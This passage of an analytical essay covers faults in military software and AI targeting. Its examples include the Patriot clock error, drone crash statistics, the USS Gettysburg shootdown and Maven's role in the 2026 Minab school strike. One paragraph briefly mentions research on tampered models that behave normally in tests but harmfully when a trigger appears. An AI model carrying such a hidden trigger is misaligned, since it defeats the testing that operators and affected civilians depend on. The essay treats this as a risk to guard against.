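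Ding shows convincingly that decisions made early can leave a crew with a bad system. The evidence that the waterfall process makes accidents more frequent is much weaker. Ding says military software typically comes from a waterfall process, so most accidents would involve waterfall software even if the process had no effect on safety. A fair comparison would include waterfall systems that have run for years without an accident and iteratively built systems that have had one. Kessel Run is the only iterative example, its success covers a single mission, and it involved a scheduling tool, which could not have caused a shootdown. All four cases are American, and Jaffe was recalling an argument from decades earlier.

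Dhahran fits the theory less well than Ding suggests. Ding writes that the Army did not prioritize the patch because specialists discounted long running times. In GAO's account, that belief explains the vague message, but officials blamed the late delivery on the difficulty of arranging wartime transport. User data reached the designers, who released a fix within five days. The Army revised the software six times during the conflict, and if Skeel is right, one revision for the Gulf created the inconsistency. Working in short cycles can therefore introduce faults as well as remove them if nobody checks how each change affects the rest of the program. High-reliability theory also explains part of the case, since the Israelis found the error because they recorded how their batteries performed.

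### What changes with machine learning

An engineer could in principle have found the Dhahran fault by reading the program, but faults in a machine-learning model usually can't be found that way. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that a trained model stores what it has learned in parameters that generally have no straightforward meaning. An image-recognition model may have hundreds of millions of them. A model's output can also change sharply after a small change in the input, and it depends in complicated ways on the training data. Designers therefore need to know where the data came from and how far test results apply outside the test conditions.

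The US Air Force learned this from an experimental target-recognition program. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a 2021 article, reports that developers first gave the program data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile. It did well in perfect conditions but much worse after a subtle change. According to Military Times, its accuracy fell to about 25 per cent while its confidence was 90 per cent. "It was confidently wrong," said Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official. The published accounts do not give the number of images, so the percentages are rough.

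Even a skilled operator could not compensate for a drop of that size. If the program made 1,000 recommendations at 90 per cent accuracy, 100 would be wrong, and an operator who caught 80 per cent of the errors would accept 20 of them. At 25 per cent accuracy, 750 would be wrong and the same operator would accept 150. In practice the operator would probably accept more than 150, because a screen showing 90 per cent confidence gives little reason to check.

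Labelling errors are harder to find because they can affect the test too. Most image-recognition models learn from examples in which a person has marked the right answer. Suppose the labellers mark every decoy missile launcher as real, and decoys appear in 5 per cent of the images. A model that reproduces their labels perfectly will score 100 per cent on a test labelled the same way, but will be wrong about one image in 20. If the labellers instead make random mistakes in 5 per cent of the test images, a perfect model will score 95 per cent and the testers may reject it.

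Designers also have to keep the data current after delivery. During the 2026 war with Iran, American forces probably struck a school. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, The Decoder's summary of Los Angeles Times reporting, links the strike to ageing databases and a missed note that the target was a school. Even a very accurate image model would not have corrected a record that still described the building as something else.

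Some decision aids add another difficulty because the contractor who assembles them did not train the model inside. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, note that Maven reportedly includes Claude, a commercial model made by Anthropic, and warn that such models may not have had enough testing for military use. They want the Pentagon to teach its technical staff how these models fail and to require suppliers to disclose any limits on how well people can interpret them. They also warn that someone could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but harmfully when it meets a trigger in use. Researchers have produced such models in experiments, and ordinary test images would not reveal the tampering, however many were used.

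### Judging the test results

Testers can only set an honest limit if they understand what a result proves. If a system succeeds in 20 out of 20 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Someone with no training in statistics may report that the system works perfectly. To rule out a failure rate above 1 per cent at the same confidence level, the testers would need 299 trials without a failure.

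Even a large test can mislead. A model that labels 980 of 1,000 images correctly scores 98 per cent, but if only ten of the images show snow, it could have got all ten wrong. A tester also learns much less from a thousand frames of one convoy, taken on one flight, than from a thousand separate encounters. A useful statement of limits would list the sensors, terrain, weather and targets the test covered, with the number of independent examples of each. Without those numbers, a warning about "unusual conditions" would be as useless to a crew as the message about "very long run times" was at Dhahran.

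The Pentagon has few people to do this work and recently cut their number. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently judges whether new American weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 the defence secretary ordered it to cut staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that its authorised civilian positions fell from 89 in May to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes on its oversight list fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. That leaves nearly four programmes for each position, up from three, and there would be almost six if the office had kept its old list.

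Some of the remaining staff told GAO that they now oversee weapons outside their expertise, and that troops are more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". Oversight is thinnest for programmes on a fast track called the middle tier of acquisition. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes were on the office's list in February 2026, although the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to oversee more of them.

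The shortage extends beyond one office. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the Pentagon could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which jobs needed AI skills. Without that information, nobody can say how many specialists the Pentagon lacks. The Pentagon's plan to fix this runs until March 2027, and GAO had received no update as of September 2025. Lyskawa's *GAO Says DOD Hasn't Analyzed Impact Of Workforce Cuts* (2026) reports that the Pentagon lost about 10 per cent of its civilian staff in 2025 without consistently analysing the effect. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* says that measuring the risks of AI-enabled systems takes expertise in software integration and data analytics, and that the test office plans to study where the workforce has gaps.

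None of these reports shows that a faulty AI system reached troops because of the cuts. The warning about hidden shortfalls comes from staff whose own office shrank, and auditors would struggle to count faults that nobody documented. In a November 2025 memorandum, the defence secretary called for less test oversight so that weapons reach troops sooner, although under the department's own guidebook testers should join AI projects from the start.

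### Ignorance or incentives?

Many people who have worked on military software would say that designers usually know better, but contracts and deadlines stop them from acting on it. The National Academies committee found that Pentagon contracts reward only timely delivery and performance, with no meaningful incentive to make software dependable or easy to change. It also found that security flaws had no perceptible effect on a defence contractor's market position, though it based this on its members' experience and expert briefings because hard data are scarce. The officer who starts a programme has usually moved through several other posts by the time it delivers. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) reports that programmes often begin with unrealistic plans, including optimistic assumptions about test performance. Wood warns that punishing developers for every failure encourages them to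 hide errors.

One way to weigh this objection is to ask who knew about each fault before it did any damage.

| Fault | Who knew beforehand | What stood in the way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No climb indicator on Aegis | An engineer at RCA | Superiors did not act |
| Patriot taking aircraft for missiles, 2003 | Operational testers | Designers did not fully fix it, and the warning did not reach training |
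| Patriot clock error, 1991 | The project office knew of the error but not the 20-hour limit | Nobody did the calculation |
| F-22 crash at the date line | Apparently nobody | No test had revealed it |
| Air Force target recognition | Nobody until the test | Unsuitable training data |
| AFATDS rewrite | Unclear | The Army chose contractors without enough knowledge of artillery |

The first two cases support the objection, and the next three look more like ignorance. Six well-known cases can't show which cause is more common, especially since a fault that somebody predicted makes a better story. The message about "very long run times" is a good test, though, because nobody stood to gain by leaving out the number. The office had already written the fix, and the missing calculation would have taken a minute, but its staff lacked an accurate idea of how crews were using Patriot.

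The two explanations overlap in the case of AFATDS, because the way the Army awarded the work determined what the programmers knew. Security rules can also determine what developers know. The National Academies committee heard that some developers may be barred from testing with real-world data, and may receive test results without the details of what caused a failure. Developers would struggle to learn from such results even if they were excellent engineers with no deadline.

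Better incentives would also increase the need for competent people. Kessel Run pays contractors for hours of work instead of a fixed product, so it can change its plans when users find a problem. Government staff then have to choose the right tasks and notice early when development is going wrong. The committee found that many government programme leads rely on technical knowledge from early in their careers that is now badly out of date. Qualification schemes for engineers could help with that, but would not have helped Jaffe, who had the relevant knowledge and needed a boss willing to act on it.

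## How much difference skill makes, and how fast it fades

The inquiries into Dhahran, the Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns can show that somebody lacked the right knowledge, but not how often a lack of skill causes failures. Drone crashes provide better numbers because there have been hundreds of them and investigators have sorted them by cause. But those numbers mainly measure how well people keep a drone flying, not how well they choose targets.

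### What investigators blame for drone crashes

Many researchers use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). An analyst reads an accident report and records the operator's unsafe acts, the conditions that made them more likely, and any failures of supervision or organisation behind those conditions. *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data* (Tvaryanas and Thompson, 2008) used it to look for repeated patterns in 95 mishaps and safety incidents involving the US Air Force's Predator. *Over a decade of UAV incidents* (Grindley, Phillips and colleagues, 2024) applied it to 77 accidents involving medium and large drones and found a human factor in 42.

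When human error contributes to an accident, US Army investigators consider five possible sources: the individual, leaders, training, standards, and support such as staff and equipment. *Review of U.S. Army Unmanned Aerial Systems Accident Reports* (Feltman, Curry and Kelley, 2018) covers all 288 Army drone accidents from fiscal years 2011 to 2015. Investigators had attributed 69 of them to human error. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* (Koch, 2021) gives later figures for two Army drones, the small Shadow and the larger Gray Eagle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Better Predator Operator Training Needed* reports that equipment problems were the main cause of Predator mishaps from 1997 to 2006, but human error caused most of the later ones.

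| Drones and period | Share of accidents involving human error | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Army, all types, 2011–15 | 24% | Feltman and colleagues |
| US Army Shadow, 2016–18 | 17% | Koch |
| US Army Shadow, 2019–21 | 40% | Koch |
| US Army Gray Eagle, 2017–21 | 41% | Koch |
| Medium and large drones, 12 years to 2024 | 55% | Grindley and colleagues |
| US Air Force Predator, after 2006 | 83% | Air & Space Forces Magazine |

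These figures do not show that Air Force crews are worse than Army crews, because the studies cover different aircraft and years and count different things. The Army review, for example, includes accidents that did as little as $2,000 of damage.

The share of crashes caused by human error can also rise when crews have not changed. Suppose a fleet has 80 crashes from equipment failure and 20 from human error in every 100,000 flying hours. If engineers cut the crashes from equipment failure to 20, the human share rises from 20 to 50 per cent, although the number of crashes from human error has not changed. Something like this may have happened with the Predator.

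Accidents per flying hour are a fairer measure. Feltman and colleagues found that soldiers in the same army had 1.19 human-error accidents per 10,000 hours with the Shadow, about twice the rate of 0.59 with the Gray Eagle. Their training and missions differed, but so did the design of the aircraft and controls.

None of the five sources in the Army's scheme is the design of the controls, which makes a design fault hard to see. Investigators blamed the individual, definitely or possibly, in 64 of the 69 accidents. Koch describes a crew that launched a drone in the wrong flight mode with its controls set to point the nose down, so it dived immediately after take-off. Another crew did not load terrain data into the control station and flew its drone into the ground. Koch recommends checklists and closer supervision, but a control station that blocked a launch in those conditions would have protected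 even careless crews. HFACS does at least have a category for the technology people work with, and Grindley and colleagues linked that category to poor decisions by operators.

Investigators judged poor training a definite factor in one of the 69 accidents and suspected it in 27. Even if every suspicion was right, poor training contributed to only about one in ten of the 288 accidents. The true figure could be higher, because the "individual" category includes people who did not know the standard they were supposed to follow.

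### How much the pilot matters in Ukraine

Skill seems to matter much more when an enemy is trying to stop the drone. Ukrainian and Russian forces rely heavily on first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into a target using video from the drone's camera. In C4ISRNET's *Of fiber optics and FPVs* (2025), an analyst who supports pilot training in a Ukrainian special forces unit estimates that the best pilots succeed on 70 to 80 per cent of missions, average pilots on 40 to 50 per cent, and new pilots on as few as 20 per cent. At those rates, a new pilot uses five drones for each success, compared with about 1.3 for one of the best.

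Other estimates of overall success are compatible with this range. Ukrinform's *Efficiency of FPV drone use by AFU, Russian forces* gives 20 to 40 per cent for both armies. A member of one drone team, writing in War on the Rocks, counted hits on 43 per cent of sorties.

Skill may not explain the whole gap between new and expert pilots. The analyst says that success also depends on having spare parts, such as radios for frequencies the Russians are not jamming, and good units may get better supplies. Experienced pilots may also turn down more hopeless missions. When the team member writing in War on the Rocks included missions the team had declined because of weather, faults or jamming, its success rate fell from 43 per cent to between 20 and 30 per cent, which implies that it had declined between 30 and 53 per cent of requests. Knowing when not to fly is also a skill, but a success rate does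 not separate it from steering well.

Matlack and Gill (2026), in *Teaching the humans in the loop*, interviewed trainers and manufacturers in Ukraine, who commonly said that up to 80 per cent of a mission's success depends on the pilot. That number is hard to interpret, because a hit requires both a competent pilot and a working, unjammed drone, and nobody can divide the credit between them by percentage. Manufacturers also have a reason to blame the pilot for a miss. The commander of one Ukrainian drone regiment has called for detailed records of how each drone and crew performs, which would be much better evidence.

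### Does automation lower the skill required?

Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone over the last part of its flight, after the operator has chosen a target, so the drone can hit even if jamming cuts the radio link. Breaking Defense (2025) reports a think tank's finding that AI guidance makes Ukrainian drones three to four times as likely to hit. If that applied to the new pilots in the trainer's estimate, their success rate would rise from 20 per cent to 60 to 80 per cent, about the same as the best pilots flying by hand. The best pilots could gain much less because they already succeed most of the time. According to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*, operators need only 30 minutes of training to use some of these drones.

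This is good evidence that guidance removes much of the need for precise steering. It does not show how much of the gap between new and expert pilots remains, which would require success rates for both groups with and without guidance. AI-guided drones were also less than 0.5 per cent of the drones Ukraine contracted for in 2024, and their early users may have been unusually capable. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) found that both armies had trouble developing and using drones with machine vision.

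A simple calculation shows how much depends on guidance being reliable. Assume that anyone hits 75 per cent of the time when it works, and that when it fails, a new pilot flying by hand hits 20 per cent of the time and an expert still hits 75. If guidance works on a share g of sorties, then:

- gap between expert and new pilot = (1 − g) × 55 percentage points

The gap between the two pilots is about 27 percentage points when the guidance works on half of sorties, and 11 when it works on 80 per cent. These figures hold only if both pilots notice when the guidance fails in time to take over, which somebody with 30 minutes of training may not do.

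So the operator needs less skill at steering but more knowledge of when the software will fail. According to Russian drone experts, the autopilot of Russia's Tyuvik drone relies on image recognition and on maps loaded before the flight. Its operator needs to know whether the maps are current and whether the target will look the way the software expects. The pilot of a fibre-optic drone, which trails a cable instead of using radio, likewise doesn't have to deal with jamming but has to plan a route around roads, power lines and anything else that could cut the cable. The Ukrainian trainer thinks 40 to 50 per cent is the best success rate anyone can achieve with these drones.

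### Forgetting, and remembering things that are no longer true

An expert whose drone steers itself on four sorties out of five gets a fifth as much practice steering by hand as before. Psychologists call the loss of unused skills "skill decay". People generally keep continuous physical skills, such as riding a bicycle, much longer than they remember long procedures or how to diagnose a rare fault. Operators of automated systems mostly need procedural and diagnostic skills.

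Operators are likely to lose the skills for intervening first because they use them least. If a system needs a person to intervene once in every 500 hours of operation, an operator who works 100 hours a year will intervene about once every five years, but will practise routine monitoring on every shift. The operator's logbook would show plenty of recent experience, nearly all of it in routine monitoring, which matters least in an emergency.

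The US Army's Shadow fleet provides some evidence that people make more mistakes when they practise less. Koch reports that the fleet flew 77,286 hours in fiscal 2017 and only about 30,700 in 2021, while the rate of more serious mishaps nearly doubled. Over roughly the same period, the share of mishaps attributed to human error rose from 17 to 40 per cent. If these figures describe broadly the same accidents, the rate of human-error mishaps rose more than fourfold, while the rate of other mishaps rose by less than half.

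The pattern is consistent with skill decay, but it is only a correlation. Koch does not say how many operators the Army had. If their number fell as fast as the flying hours, each operator had as much practice as before. The Gray Eagle also doesn't show the same pattern. Its flying hours fell by 30 per cent in fiscal 2021, but the human share of its accidents did not change, although one year may be too short for skills to fade.

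Training can also go out of date even when the operator remembers it perfectly. According to a 2024 analysis on The Republic of Agora, drones need new software, sensors or radios every six to 12 weeks to remain effective, and Matlack and Gill expect a system built today to be vulnerable to new countermeasures within six months. By the trainer's estimate, a pilot in Ukraine needs at least three months to reach beginner level, so the drone may change once or twice in that time. Outdated training could be more dangerous than forgetting, because the operator will carry out the old procedure with confidence, when someone who had forgotten it might stop to look it up.

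Ukraine responds by keeping its instructors in touch with the fighting. At one military training centre, according to Matlack and Gill, they must practise with other experienced operators for two or three days a month. Individual instructors also control 30 per cent of the curriculum, so they can change that part without waiting for headquarters.

Crews lose shared knowledge when people move. If each member of a crew of five has a one-in-three chance of being posted elsewhere in a year, only about 13 per cent of crews will be intact after a year. The newcomers may be qualified but not know which of the ship's systems has been unreliable, or whose reports to double-check.

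### USS Gettysburg, 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg directed air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and the ships around it, but had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before it fired on American jets, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. It arrived in the Red Sea on 18 December 2024, and its crew took no part in planning the group's attack three days later on the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been firing on ships there.

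Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts that night, drawing on the Navy's investigation. The carrier launched its aircraft at about 5 p.m. From about 6 until just after 9, the ships and jets lost Link 16, the data network they use to share their positions. The Houthis responded sooner than expected with drones and cruise missiles, and commanders switched some of the strike aircraft to defending the ships. The change surprised the captain of the Gettysburg, who raised concerns with superiors.

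As the jets returned, some messages went unanswered, and observers on the Gettysburg came to believe every friendly aircraft had landed. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage so its helicopter could land, and restored the coverage only shortly before firing. Two F/A-18s were still approaching the carrier, and the system showed them as "unknown". The crew mistook the first for an anti-ship cruise missile.

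At 11.25 p.m. GMT the Gettysburg fired a missile at an F/A-18. The jet's two aviators saw the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. A second missile, fired within about a minute, passed one or two plane lengths behind another F/A-18. The crew targeted a third but did not fire. Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us," yet the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

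The ship's IFF equipment had been failing intermittently for weeks. Sometimes it showed old replies, and sometimes it did not match replies to the ships' shared radar picture. The people on watch did not know it was failing that night. The Navy later found that the problem affected other warships and came partly from software.

That gap in their knowledge mattered so much because a fault in the IFF equipment makes silence much weaker evidence of a missile. Suppose working IFF gets a reply from 98 of every 100 friendly aircraft. A missile never replies, so silence is 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet. If a fault makes the equipment miss half the replies, silence is only about twice as likely from a missile. Someone who knew about the fault would have had good reason to check before firing, but without that knowledge, silence would have looked like strong evidence of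 an attack.

The investigators blamed both people and equipment. They concluded that the decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to the captain. They found that the captain had lost track of the situation and that the captain's team could not help. They also found that the captain could have understood and reduced the problems with the equipment and the crew's skills, and that action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. One official in the group complained that its joint practice at sea had been too short to try something, see it fail and try again. The Navy removed the captain in January 2025.

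U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy's public summary, lists too little integrated training, a lack of cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for crew members speaking up when they think something is wrong. It does not mention the IFF identification system or the Link 16 data link, so a researcher who relied on it alone would classify the accident as a purely human failure.

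More practice together would probably have helped, because the crew's most damaging beliefs were about other people's aircraft and the state of shared equipment. Reliable IFF might have prevented the shootdown even without that practice. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives, according to TWZ. Doing both was sensible, but if such accidents become rarer, it will be hard to tell which remedy worked.

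### New specialists

Armed forces are also creating full-time jobs for people who work with autonomous systems. Nieberg (2026), in *The Army's new drone-first soldiers are already graduating from training school*, reports that the US Army trains about 30 soldiers a week as drone specialists, under the job code 15X. At that pace, the school would train roughly 1,500 a year.

In October 2026 the Army added a more senior specialism, the 390A robotics technician. Lawrence (2026), in *Army Special Forces graduate first batch of Robotics Technician Integrators*, describes the first ten graduates, all warrant officers, the Army's technical experts. Their 19-week course covered AI, writing code, and using air and ground robots, sensors and electronic warfare equipment. They will advise commanders on how to use these systems in operations and training. Fletcher (2026), in *US Army creates robotics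 technician job to focus on drone warfare*, explains that they can also program, build and repair them.

The job partly addresses this problem, because a brigade's robotics technician is expected to notice when an update has made last year's training wrong. One graduate told Lawrence that the course teaches "with the understanding that the technology will evolve". But a drone's software or radios can change up to three times during the 19-week course, so graduates will need to keep learning from units in the field, as Ukraine's instructors do.

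There is no evidence yet that the technicians reduce errors or make units more effective. The first ten have barely started, and even good results would be hard to credit to the course, because the people selected might have improved a brigade without it. The Army chose them through interviews, a psychological assessment and a test of coding and robotics knowledge, and one already had nearly 20 years of experience with drones.

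The Army's acting chief of staff says the specialism will spread across the service. There won't be enough technicians for every brigade at first, so the Army could measure how much difference they make by choosing at random which brigades get one early. It could then put all the brigades through the same exercises, with failing guidance and out-of-date maps, and compare the results.

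## Competence needs time: reviewing AI targeting recommendations at speed

To find and reject a bad target, even a skilled reviewer needs enough time for a proper check, data recent enough to reveal the error, and the authority to keep the target off the list. Training provides none of these, and without them an expert's approval is little more reliable than a beginner's.

Suppose a headquarters has 20 target reviewers who each work 12 hours a day. They have 14.4 minutes per target if they must review 1,000 a day, and 2.9 minutes if they must review 5,000. A proper check might take 30 minutes, because the reviewer has to find recent imagery, compare it with the database entry and look at what stands nearby. At that rate, the team can check 480 targets a day. In the table's scenario, 5 per cent of targets are wrong, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the wrong ones they check and approve all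 the unchecked targets unread.

| Targets a day | Minutes for each | Share properly checked | Wrong targets on the list | Wrong targets approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 480 | 30 | 100% | 24 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 14.4 | 48% | 50 | 31 |
| 5,000 | 2.9 | 9.6% | 250 | 231 |

Going from 480 to 5,000 targets multiplies the workload by about ten and the number of wrong approvals by nearly 50. At 5,000 targets, these experts catch less than 8 per cent of the errors, while the weak operator in the earlier example caught 20 per cent. In practice, reviewers would probably skim every file instead of reading one in ten. Skimming would catch obvious errors but miss those that only a second source can reveal.

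The results also depend on what happens to the files nobody has read. If reviewers could hold them back, the team would approve about five bad targets a day, however many the software proposed. More time would not help with old data, though, because a seven-year-old photograph shows only what a building looked like seven years ago.

### How a recommendation reaches a commander

Armed forces distinguish deliberate targets, which staff choose and study in advance, from dynamic targets, which appear during the fighting. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, a panel discussion from about three months into the war, explains how Maven is used for both. One speaker, the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan, led Project Maven, the programme that grew into the current system. He said that Maven combines about 170 sources of information, and that software for detecting,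 classifying and tracking objects is still at its core.

After the software or an analyst finds a possible target, staff must nominate it, and a commander, usually a three-star officer, decides whether to strike. For a dynamic target, this can take less than ten minutes. Especially sensitive targets may go up to the defence secretary or the White House.

Sources disagree about what Claude, the Anthropic model inside Maven, contributes. The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, New York Times reporting published in the Oman Observer, states that Claude does not directly create targets. Both could be true if Claude ranks or summarises sites that other parts of the system have found, but neither account says whether it does.

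Reviewers have to confirm that the target matches its description in the file and estimate who else the strike might harm. Amy McAuliffe, a former senior CIA official on the same panel, thought the principles behind both tasks become harder to follow as targeting gets faster. When the Defense Intelligence Agency's data on a site are old, intelligence officers are also supposed to verify them against imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, according to the Oman Observer. Reviewers can do this only if the file shows how old its information is or they think to ask.

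The panel's chair, the journalist Missy Ryan, compared the approval process in a public demonstration of Maven to clicking through a human resources course. Another panellist, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, counted four clicks. A sales demonstration may leave out hours of analysts' work, so it is poor evidence of how long real reviews take.

### Faster, but how accurate?

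In a statement to Congress in May, the Pentagon's chief AI officer credited Maven and a related data platform with helping American forces strike more than 13,000 targets and cutting targeting timelines "from days into seconds" (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). Stanley also said the time needed to synchronise targeting across the region fell "from weeks to hours". EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), summarising a Bloomberg investigation, reports that work on proposed target lists fell from hours to minutes. These figures presumably cover different stages of the process, and none shows how long a person spent checking each target.

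According to Feldstein, the 13,000 strikes took place over about 38 days, an average of roughly 340 a day. Feldstein estimated that 1,000 strikes in a day would leave about 70 seconds for each decision, although dividing 24 hours by 1,000 gives 86. The estimate holds only if one person takes every decision in turn and nobody has studied the targets beforehand, which is unlikely for the opening day of a planned campaign. It is a useful warning about the final approval step, but it is not a measurement, and the Pentagon has not published actual review times.

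Stanley's statement describes AI as often more accurate than an analyst working alone but gives no error rate. The best-known accuracy figures are old. In Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Military Times repeats, Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, while human analysts identified 84 per cent. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. Image recognition has improved since then, so these figures are a poor guide to Maven in 2026. They also measure only whether software can recognise an object in a picture, not whether the record behind a target is right.

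Feldstein cited reports of an error rate of about 10 per cent for comparable Israeli systems in Gaza but knew of no figure for the Iran war. Among 13,000 targets, even a 1 per cent error rate would mean 130 wrong ones. Shanahan wants the Pentagon to compare the performance of people alone, machines alone and the two together. That comparison would show whether Maven's reviewers improve its results.

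Critics have no error rate to cite, so they have turned to counts of civilian deaths. The headline of Shabibi's article, for example, linked the military's adoption of AI to a rise in deaths. Airwars, a London-based group, counts civilian casualties from American strikes in Somalia, among other places. A rise there after the military began using AI would be, at most, weak evidence that AI was the cause. If commanders carry out three times as many strikes and each is as risky as before, deaths will roughly triple with or without AI. The count could also rise because rules for approving strikes were loosened, fighting moved into towns or reporting from the ground improved. A fair test would compare civilian deaths per strike, for similar targets under similar rules, between units that used the software and units that did not.

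### Minab, 28 February 2026

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, lay within the same walled compound as a Revolutionary Guard base. The Associated Press investigation *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) found that the building had once belonged to the base but had been fenced off and converted more than a decade before the war. Satellite images analysed by The Washington Post show new separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, March 2026).

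The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times report, says an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and wrote a note about them. The analyst's digital tool wasn't linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry, which still described an Iranian naval facility. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and in 2020 congressional auditors reported long-standing deficiencies.

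The war began on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. When staff at the school heard that bombs were falling on Tehran, they started phoning parents to collect their children. According to the Associated Press, one father collected his son, headed to the supermarket and heard the explosions ten minutes later. Other children were still waiting to be collected. EconoTimes reported that a UN fact-finding mission concluded that two cruise missiles hit the school, though the Associated Press could not verify the number.

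Airwars' count of the dead is the most useful because it rests on named individuals. Airwars spent months checking names and identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, none older than 13. It puts the full toll at between 157 and 168. The UN mission also reported 157 dead and 123 children. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor gave a total of 156. The Associated Press reports that Iranian state media settled on 168 dead, while CNN attributes a higher figure to them, 168 children and 14 adults (*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Egypt Independent, 2026).

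President Trump first blamed Iran. In May, Shalev reports, the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. In June, Trump said he did not think the United States was responsible. The Pentagon has not published the inquiry. Everything known about its findings comes from officials and others who spoke to journalists, mostly anonymously. Some of them may have wanted to protect their offices.

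### What went wrong before the strike

The accounts are most consistent about the outdated record. One US official told the Associated Press that the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school. CNN's sources also blamed outdated intelligence, at least in part. Another official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

It is less clear who checked the target before the war. American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which staff confirm that the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets beforehand, but The Decoder could not establish whether the review included vetting.

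The workload was also growing. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* cites Washington Post reporting that hundreds of new locations were added to the lists of potential targets in the weeks before the attack. It is unclear whether the school was among them.

Bloomberg's investigation, published in September, is the main source for the claim that AI contributed. According to EconoTimes, people involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the site a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. They also thought some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Russian summary of the same investigation, lists the causes as outdated intelligence, late updates to satellite imagery and excessive trust in AI.

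Bloomberg did not report that software ordered or carried out the attack, and the retired general David Petraeus also believes that a person made the final decision. That is little evidence of a good review, because a commander who approves a list without questioning it has also made the final decision.

Staff cuts may have removed another late chance to catch the error in the Minab target record. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sharply reduced the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the Pentagon created at Congress's direction. Wes Bryant, who used to work there, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped its work on updating lists of protected sites such as schools and hospitals. Bloomberg found that specialists in civilian harm did not assess the Minab site before the strike, and linked their absence partly to the cuts. But the cuts did not create the error. Bryant also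 said the lists were already well known to be out of date, and the target record had been wrong for years under earlier administrations.

According to Shalev, the UN mission wrote to Washington three times without a reply and reached its conclusions without the Pentagon's evidence. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission's finding that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence". The mission thought that American forces had deliberately aimed at the building without properly verifying what it was. The leaked accounts agree on the main point, since they all describe missiles that hit the intended building.

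### Old data, too much trust or too few experts

Shanahan doubts that AI was the root cause. He said the building was probably a deliberate target that had been in the database for years, and that newer imagery might have looked much like the old. If so, a staff with paper maps and no AI could have made the same mistake. Shanahan admitted he had few facts about the case, and as a founder of Project Maven he has some reason to defend it. But he also told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

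The claim that any method would have missed the school is hard to defend, because an analyst had already spotted it. The New York Times reported that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old, which dates it to about 2019. By then the separate entrances had existed for at least three years, and the play area was visible on Google Earth, so even the old imagery may have shown signs of a school if it was sharp enough. Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) includes a newer satellite image, from December 2025, that shows people in front of the building and what looks like fresh paint on the grounds and walls.

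Feldstein thinks reviewers were inclined to accept what the system presented and had too little time to ask how old it was. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, makes a related point in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and he says AI that merely copies existing tasks can make such errors happen faster. This fits the evidence from Bloomberg's sources and the experiments on automation bias, but nobody has shown that the same staff would have checked the building more carefully without Maven.

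The decline of targeting as a profession could explain why nobody asked. Shanahan described it to the Los Angeles Times as a moribund career field that had withered during two decades of counterterrorism. As early as 2017, he could barely find people to fill its jobs. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Central Command probably did not have enough targeting experts and that the military as a whole does not. Hunting an individual militant, which can involve watching one house for days, gives staff little practice at checking hundreds of fixed sites. But the shortage of experts could explain this mistake only if inexperienced people handled the Minab file, and no published account identifies who did.

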